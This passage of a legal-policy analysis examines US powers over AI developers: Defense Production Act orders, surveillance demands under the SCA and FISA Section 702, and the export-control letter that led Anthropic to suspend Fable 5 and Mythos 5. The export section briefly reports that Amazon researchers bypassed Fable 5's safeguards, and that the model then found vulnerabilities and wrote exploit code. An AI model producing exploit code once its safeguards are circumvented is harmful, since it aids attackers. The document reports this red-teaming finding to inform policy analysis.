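The government would begin with its power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which seems to cover a data centre however it is classified. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) found evidence that Congress had computers in mind when it added critical infrastructure to the definition. A Senate committee said it had relied partly on a commission that counted computing equipment and software as critical infrastructure. Baker thought the government might put its own cloud computing needs first in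 a crisis, and might use the Act's separate energy powers to route electricity to server farms.

The cloud companies and developers could reply that the president must first make the two findings the Act requires for controlling the civilian market, one on scarcity and one on defense needs. The government might answer that the Act requires those findings only for materials and that computing time is a service. No court has decided the question.

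Shortages of advanced chips could make scarcity fairly easy to show. The second finding would be harder, because it concerns what national defense requires. The government could point to a military project that needed a specific number of chips for a specific number of months. But if its real purpose were to stop other companies from training models, it would have trouble explaining why defense needed so much computing power. An order on that scale would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine, because it would decide who may build the technology.

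Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Act, read literally, appears to allow these measures, but notes that people dispute whether they are feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Baker suspects that the allocation power is worded so broadly that presidents may hesitate to use it.

### What a company could do on receiving an order

A company that thinks an order is unlawful could first reject it in writing on one of the regulation's grounds. Bullock warned, according to Courthouse News, that the government may try to overrule such a rejection and that a lawsuit would be a realistic prospect if neither side backed down. The company would then have to choose between complying while it sues and refusing outright.

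Bullock expects most companies to comply under protest, because wilful refusal is a crime, and to immediately ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order. This short-term order keeps things as they are until the judge can hear the case properly, and courts can sometimes grant one within days. The Act gives federal district courts jurisdiction over disputes about it. But the judge would have few recent precedents to rely on, since Baker found that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

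Complying under protest works better when the demand is easy to reverse. If Anthropic served the Pentagon first for two weeks and then won in court, it could go back to serving customers in the old order. Handing over model weights would be harder to undo, because even if a judge ordered the government to delete them, Anthropic would have trouble checking that every copy was gone. A developer facing a demand for weights would therefore need a restraining order before the delivery date.

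A developer could also be sued for complying. Baker reads the Act's protection from damages as not covering tort claims, which people bring when someone's carelessness or a faulty product injures them. A developer that removed a model's safeguards under orders might therefore still have to defend itself in court if the model then contributed to someone's injury.

Refusing would be riskier for a company, because it could lead to prosecution or a contempt ruling. Refusal might make sense if the company could never undo the effects of complying, or if it wanted to make the government defend its reading of the Act in public.

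Companies can also appeal to Congress, which has to keep renewing the Act. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, warned that using the Act as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Many disputes would end before the government issued an order. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behavior. By the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had accepted them for classified work.

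### Sending the same order to every US developer

Title I does not limit how many companies the president can send orders to, so he could send one to each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on the same day.

Under the system Obama set up in 2012, each order has to support a programme that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. One finding could support all five orders. The president or his delegate must also consider each company capable of doing the work, which would be easy to show if the order asked a frontier developer for its existing service. Officials would have to explain why they needed five models when one might do, but they could cite Trump's June memorandum, which describes a dangerous dependence on single vendors and directs agencies to buy from several.

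The government would find it harder to make the same demand of every developer if the demand went beyond existing services. Developers sell different products on different terms, so what counts as an existing product for one may be a new product for another. An order for a model's weights would raise different arguments at Meta than at Anthropic if Meta had already published the model. The government might have to win the same dispute several times on different facts.

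Allocating computing power would require less repetition, because a few large cloud companies control much of the capacity that developers rent. If the scarcity findings applied, the president could also make them once for the whole market.

A court victory for one developer wouldn't automatically protect the others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a government policy for anyone who isn't a party to the case. If Anthropic won an injunction, Google would still have to obey its own order unless it sued too. A ruling from the federal appeals court in San Francisco would help the other developers more, because it would bind lower courts across the western states, and four of the five developers are based in California.

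## Orders to hand over data and assist surveillance

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but governments demand users' data from AI developers every day. OpenAI alone received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. US authorities mostly make these demands under laws Congress wrote for phone companies and email providers.

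### Warrants and orders under the Stored Communications Act

Police and prosecutors investigating a crime usually rely on the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. It covers "electronic communication services", which let users send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. The paperwork depends on what investigators want:

- For a customer's name, address and payment details, they need only a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval.
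- For most other records, such as who wrote to whom and when, they need a court order. A judge must find specific facts showing that the records matter to the investigation.
- For the content of messages they need a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

As written, the Stored Communications Act lets police get some older messages without a warrant. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution doesn't allow this for email, and large providers have insisted on warrants for content ever since. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) also requires a warrant for content.

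The Act bars a company from telling a user about a demand only if a judge issues a nondisclosure order, or gag order. To get one, prosecutors must argue that warning the user would endanger someone or seriously damage the investigation. Microsoft sued over these orders in 2016, after receiving nearly 2,600 of them in 18 months, more than two-thirds with no end date. It dropped the case the next year, when the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop routinely asking for orders with no end date. OpenAI's policy is to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it, and to notify them afterwards once a gag order expires. A company can ask the court to narrow or cancel either the demand or the gag order.

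### National security letters

The FBI can issue a national security letter without going to a judge. A senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying, and the company must then supply a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. The FBI can't use the letter to obtain the content of messages.

The FBI can also forbid the company to mention the letter, except to its lawyers and the staff who have to deal with it. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not speak about it freely until 2015. Under rules Congress adopted in 2015, a company can object to a gag by notifying the FBI, and the government then has 30 days to ask a judge to uphold it. The company can also ask a court to set aside the letter itself. CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare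 argued that the gag rules violated their freedom of speech, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2017.

### FISA orders and Section 702 directives

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a special court whose judges sit in secret and usually hear only from the government. To get an ordinary FISA order, officials must show probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. The order can also require a company to provide "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary" for the surveillance, according to wording quoted by ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies.

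Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, doesn't require a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for targeting foreigners outside the United States, and the court approves them for up to a year. Officials then choose the targets and send companies directives to hand over the targets' communications. anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. One approval can support directives to every provider in the country, so the government doesn't need a new one for each company.

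Companies must keep both FISA orders and directives secret. A company can challenge a directive before the FISA court. The government can ask the same court to enforce the directive, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it still refuses.

#### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions, the last of which ran to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026). The section was automatically repealed that day, but companies that had already received directives must still obey them. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the directives, and the protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, stay in force until the directives expire. In March 2026 the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance, so the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection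 can continue until 17 March 2027.

*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that some members of Congress feared companies would stop complying and go to court. Advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Precedent supported that expectation, because in 2008 the FISA court enforced a directive under similar transition wording after the underlying statute had expired.

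It is less clear whether officials could now send a first directive to an AI developer that had received none before June. The March approval survives, which suggests that they could, but the transition rules refer to directives already issued.

Congress may soon restore the section. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that in November Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pushing to renew it before the new Congress took office. Supporters reportedly hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but this was still undecided on 18 November (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' messages. The FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383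 in 2022.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target once the current approval ends. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could not bind a developer by itself.

### Whether these laws cover AI developers

Congress passed the SCA and Section 702 before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and whether they cover AI developers depends on definitions that the two laws partly share. Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider", which until 2024 meant phone companies, the two kinds of provider in the SCA, and other communication companies with access to messages. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the SCA's definitions therefore affect the government's foreign intelligence powers as well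 as ordinary police work.

A hosted chatbot seems to fit those definitions fairly well. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that prompts and replies are the content of electronic communications. Courts have applied that term to exchanges between a person and a website for more than 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the SCA probably covers many chatbots.

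Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* takes the opposite view of consumer chatbots. It cites a court order that made OpenAI give millions of chats to its opponents in a copyright case. That is fairly weak evidence, since the order came from a private lawsuit and the chats were anonymized. The comparison with websites is more direct. A federal agent also cited the Stored Communications Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old form.

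If a developer argues that it is an SCA provider, so that police need a warrant for its users' chats, it is also arguing that it is the kind of company that could receive a Section 702 directive.

#### The wider definition of 2024

In 2022 the FISA court sided with an unidentified company that had refused to take part in Section 702 surveillance. According to sources cited in the National Criminal Justice Association's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*, the judges found that a data centre service didn't meet the definition of a provider because it didn't itself let users send or receive messages. The appeals ruling, quoted in emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023), applied the definition to each service separately, so a company can be a provider for one of its products and not for another.

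Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excluded homes, restaurants, community facilities, and hotels and other public accommodation. In the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a technical modification. A lawmaker quoted by the Brennan Center said it closed a loophole that the court had pointed out.

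Privacy groups thought the new wording covered far more than data centres. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed But Remains Classified* argued that it would include any business that offers its customers wifi. Senator Warner promised to narrow the wording, and a later proposal would have done so by referring to classified information, so the public could not have known which companies it covered. Members of the 2025–26 Congress were still introducing bills to narrow the definition or end the 2024 change, such as H.R. 7816 (contents listed by Bill Sponsor).

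The plain wording of the 2024 definition covers a cloud company whose servers store chatbot conversations. It probably covers the developer too, either as a remote computing service or because the developer has access to the servers. But this is an inference from the text. No published ruling applies the definition to an AI company, and no frontier developer has confirmed receiving a directive.

### The CLOUD Act and the All Writs Act

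In 2013 Microsoft refused to obey an SCA warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. A judge still issues the warrant under the SCA, and the same rules on gag orders apply.

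The CLOUD Act also lets the US government make agreements that allow other countries' police to send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. If a US warrant concerns a foreigner living abroad, and complying would break the law of a country with an agreement, the company can ask the judge to cancel or change the warrant.

OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish company and tells governments outside Ireland to go through Irish legal channels. That arrangement might not stop an American warrant, because if staff in San Francisco can open the Irish company's files, a US court could well decide that the American company controls those files.

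The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to exercise their powers. Prosecutors use it when they have a warrant but need help that no other law requires anyone to give. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help. The Act has no gag rule, but a judge can seal the case. A company can challenge the order before the judge who issued it and then appeal.

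### What the powers reach at an AI company

#### Stored conversations

Investigators already use chatbot records in cases ranging from vandalism to child exploitation. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 such criminal and civil cases in two years. Investigators don't always need the developer's help to get these records. In *United States v. Heppner*, the FBI got a defendant's exchanges with Claude from devices it had seized at his home, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers*.

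The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which federal agents got a warrant in September 2025 ordering OpenAI to disclose a ChatGPT user's name, login details and IP addresses. The agents knew the suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover investigator about some of his prompts, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified him by that prompt and ChatGPT's answers. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI.

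Such demands appear to be growing quickly from a low base, judging by the companies' own counts. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 lists 13 requests for content, such as prompts and uploaded files, compared with 146 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests it received in late 2025. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the first half of 2025 lists no requests, and the company reported two content requests for the following six months. As of 23 July 2026, its *Transparency Hub* did not yet list a report for 2026.

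| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

*Brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data, for periods up to December 2025. The counts exclude US national security demands.*

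Pfefferkorn worries that police could use warrants to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find a hundred. Police have used similar "geofence" warrants to request Google's location records for every phone near a crime scene, and these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. An AI developer could likewise keep fewer chats or delete them sooner.

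The Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. It held that police conduct a search when they get a person's location history from a company, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Chat histories can reveal at least as much as location records, so the holding that this is a search probably helps chatbot users. Courts still have to decide how broad a warrant for prompts can be.

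#### Live monitoring and technical changes

Police would need a wiretap order from a judge to follow a user's conversations as they happen, and intelligence agencies would need a FISA order or directive. A developer could comply without changing the model, by copying prompts and replies as they pass through its servers. No American developer is publicly known to have done this, although the technical obstacles look small.

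A developer could more easily fight an order that changed the service itself. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered an FBI order to use a car's emergency-call system to listen to the people inside. The court ruled for the company that ran the system because the eavesdropping stopped it from working for the customer. Secretly copying chats wouldn't interfere with a chatbot in that way. But an order to make the model question a user on the FBI's behalf would change the service, and a developer could cite the 2003 case against it. There is no public evidence that anyone has sought such an order.

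FISA's "technical assistance" wording and the All Writs Act might let the government order smaller changes, such as switching off automatic deletion for one account. British law more explicitly allows the government to order companies to make technical changes.

#### Control of a model

These laws are poorly suited to controlling a model, because each authorizes help with getting information about somebody. Model weights are neither a customer's messages nor a record of a customer's account. A judge could issue a warrant for a weights file as evidence, for example if prosecutors suspected a company of stealing it, but this would not entitle the Pentagon to run the model. The All Writs Act is more flexible, but it only lets a court support powers it already has. A court could not use it to order the retraining that officials threatened to force under the Defense Production Act unless the retraining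 served a case before it.

Access to user data could give a government considerable power over people, since users tell chatbots about their health, work and politics, but it wouldn't let officials decide what the model does for everyone else.

### Whether rival companies have resisted together

American phone and internet companies faced secret government demands for years before AI developers did. Their responses are the best available evidence on whether competitors help each other refuse.

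After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked phone companies for their customers' call records. USA Today reported in 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed and that Qwest had refused. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer that he had refused because the agency had no warrant. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it couldn't confirm that they had contracts with the NSA to supply the records. Nacchio also claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, but he was defending himself against insider-trading charges at the time, and the jury convicted him. If the original report was right about even one of the other companies, Qwest's refusal protected its own customers but did little to stop the programme.

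Qwest could refuse because it had received only a request. Yahoo received binding directives in 2007, under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and challenged them in the FISA court. It lost in April 2008 and appealed. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, and Yahoo began to comply in May. It lost the appeal in August. (This was also the case in which the court enforced directives after their statute had expired.)

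Yahoo had to keep this secret. The appeals court published a censored ruling in January 2009 that left out Yahoo's name, and the government didn't allow the company to confirm its role until 2013.

In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post published NSA slides, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, about a programme called PRISM, which collected data from internet companies under Section 702 and its predecessor. One slide dated each company's entry:

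- Microsoft: September 2007
- Yahoo: March 2008 (though the court records suggest it held out until May)
- Google: January 2009
- Facebook: June 2009
- Paltalk: December 2009
- YouTube: September 2010
- Skype: February 2011
- AOL: March 2011
- Apple: October 2012

The later dates are weak evidence of resistance, because Yahoo's is the only publicly known court fight from those years and the agency may have approached some companies later than others. The dates do show that the government could approach competitors one at a time, while the gag kept Yahoo from warning the next company or sharing its legal arguments.

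Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, responded more drastically by shutting down. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer, now known to be Snowden, and obtained orders for the encryption keys that protected every customer's traffic. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first handed them over as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He supplied one and closed the service on 8 August, telling customers that the law prevented him from explaining why. Another company, Silent Circle, shut down its email service the next day, before receiving any order.

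The Lavabit case is probably the closest precedent for using surveillance law to demand model weights, because the government demanded the email company's own encryption key rather than a customer's message. But the case settles little, since the appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014 mainly because Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, hadn't raised his best arguments in time. A frontier developer would also find it much harder to close in protest, as Lavabit did, with billions of dollars of investors' money at stake.

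Other technology companies supported Apple when it publicly fought government demands for help unlocking iPhones. In October 2015, prosecutors in Brooklyn asked a judge to use the All Writs Act to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's iPhone, and in February 2016 he refused. By then, a judge in California had ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the iPhone passcode of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers up to a month. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon signed a joint brief supporting Apple, and other companies filed their own. The day before the hearing, the government said it might have found another way into the phone. It soon dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether Apple had to write the software.

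Apple's rivals risked very little by signing a brief, and none of them was disobeying an order of its own. But they could join in only because they knew about the order to Apple. The Snowden leaks similarly prompted Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn to ask the FISA court in 2013 for permission to publish how many national security demands they received. They settled in January 2014 for the right to publish broad ranges. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023.

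AI developers now report under the same system. OpenAI says it received between 0 and 249 national security demands in the second half of 2025. Anthropic says it received between 0 and 99 in all of 2024, a figure it publishes after a one-year delay. Both ranges start at zero, so a reader can't tell whether either company received any. If one of them were challenging a directive today, the other might not find out for years. The public still doesn't officially know which company won in the FISA court in 2022, and Congress changed the definition for every provider within two years of that ruling.

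## Export licences as a power to withdraw a model

Export control law can give the US government more control over a model than surveillance law, which mainly gives it information about a developer's users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

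### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president regulate exports of technology and other items, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs the rated-order system, administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Most American products fall under the rules, but most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a code, which helps determine the countries to which exporting it requires a licence. Other rules require a licence even for unlisted items if, for example, the recipient is a foreign military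 intelligence service.

If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in the same office, US law treats that as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule applies to colleagues on work or student visas, but not to green-card holders.

BIS usually changes the rules by publishing a regulation. It can also send one company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for a stated export. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before issuing a public rule on the same subject.

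The penalties for breaking export controls are much heavier than those in the Defense Production Act. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4819, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

BIS had tried to control AI models once before. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, although many accounts say that the administration rescinded it when it made that announcement. The control list still had an entry for model weights when Commerce wrote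 to Anthropic in June, but the department had told its staff to ignore it. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including that entry, on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

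Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of these findings.

Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities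 were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could have access to either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that it threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

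#### Why Americans lost access too

According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer can usually see roughly where a user is connecting from, and a bank card has a billing address, but neither shows citizenship, so a French student in Boston looks much like an American one. Many people also reach a model through an employer's account or another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are. Anthropic had no grace period to sort this out, and it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

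Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is plausible, since it gave every American customer a reason to complain to Washington. But there was also a real practical problem, because the letter covered foreigners inside the country too, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded them.

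In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for verifying users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply with another letter of this kind by cutting off only foreign users. American users would keep their access, but officials might be more willing to send the letter because fewer voters would notice.

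#### How the controls ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick could change the list at any time or bring back the licence requirement, according to The State of AI, a small news site. His letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for a few more days the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the public version was not. (OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners on the same day.)

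On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, he said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops it more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for testing.

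#### Which account the evidence supports

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company reports that every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce Fable 5's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could easily have checked. The government hasn't published any technical evidence.

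Officials had reason to worry, however, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the abilities of Mythos 5 from the general public. A tester had bypassed some of them, and nobody could be sure what else would get through. Anthropic itself says that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass.

The government's choice of target is harder to defend. If weaker models could do the same things, the concern should have applied to them too, but Rozenshtein noted reports that officials planned no similar controls on other models. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. It is reasonable to suspect that the earlier dispute caused the letter, though none of this proves it.

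### Whether the law allowed it

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let outside lawyers examine its legal basis. Two of the fullest analyses are Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both describe the letter's legal theory as new and question parts of it.

#### The two provisions in the letter

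The letter relied first on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service, or serve its purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including people with no link to a military or intelligence agency. It also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce's best answer is that access can be diverted. A Chinese agency could use an account in Denmark, and Anthropic couldn't necessarily tell. Officials seem to have had this in mind. Semafor reported their concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of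 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks". But the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that a spy might find useful. Mayer Brown calls a requirement that broad, on those grounds, unprecedented.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits the case better in some ways, because it isn't tied to particular countries and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But it covers only technologies that the government has already identified as emerging, through a process involving several agencies and public notice. There is no public sign that the government did this for Anthropic's models before 12 June.

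#### Whether a model is something the rules cover

Both provisions require an item to export. Model weights fit that description well, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". Section 744.22 also applies to items not on the control list, so deleting the entry for weights in November did not stop BIS from sending another letter about them.

But the June letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown believes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

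#### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, they receive only the answer, and the weights stay on the server. Reddie calls this "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The Commerce Department would have to show that giving users abroad this access amounts to sending the model out of the country, and that giving it to foreigners inside the United States is a "release" of technology or source code.

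BIS's statements count against both. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software or computing power on its servers, provided they can't download the software or obtain its code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

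BIS's next big rule on remote access, in November 2026, didn't abandon this position. It aimed to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful American chips in other countries' data centres, mainly by requiring a licence for the chips themselves if they were going to a data centre that would serve such customers. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old view about remote use without completely overturning it.

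Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If distillation can copy much of what a model does, then perhaps letting people use the model does release its technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, because it has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of distilling its models.

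Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. With enough work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not the finished program. By that reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn every use of a model into a release. This seems right for ordinary users, who could never ask enough questions to distil a model. It is less convincing for a lab that sends millions of queries through fake accounts, but a rule aimed at that lab would target bulk use and wouldn't need to stop a foreigner from asking one question.

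Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some individual answers are themselves technology. The EAR already cover certain tools for conducting cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build one might need a licence. This is probably the government's strongest argument about hosted models, because the user plainly receives the answer, but the letter didn't include it. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would also have to show that Fable 5's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

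#### Published and informational material

Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, the EAR don't apply to published software and technology. According to Harvard Law Review, this gave Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the regulations, because Fable 5 was widely available. The exception wouldn't cover Mythos 5, which only a few partners had, and it's doubtful that it would cover Fable 5's weights, which Anthropic has never made public.

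The exception for published material does create a difficulty for the government, though. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving its technology, then Anthropic had offered that technology to anybody who wanted a subscription, which looks a lot like publication. If using it does not, there was no export to license. Commerce might respond that material counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Fable 5's answers. The exception is a much more serious obstacle for a model whose weights anyone can download.

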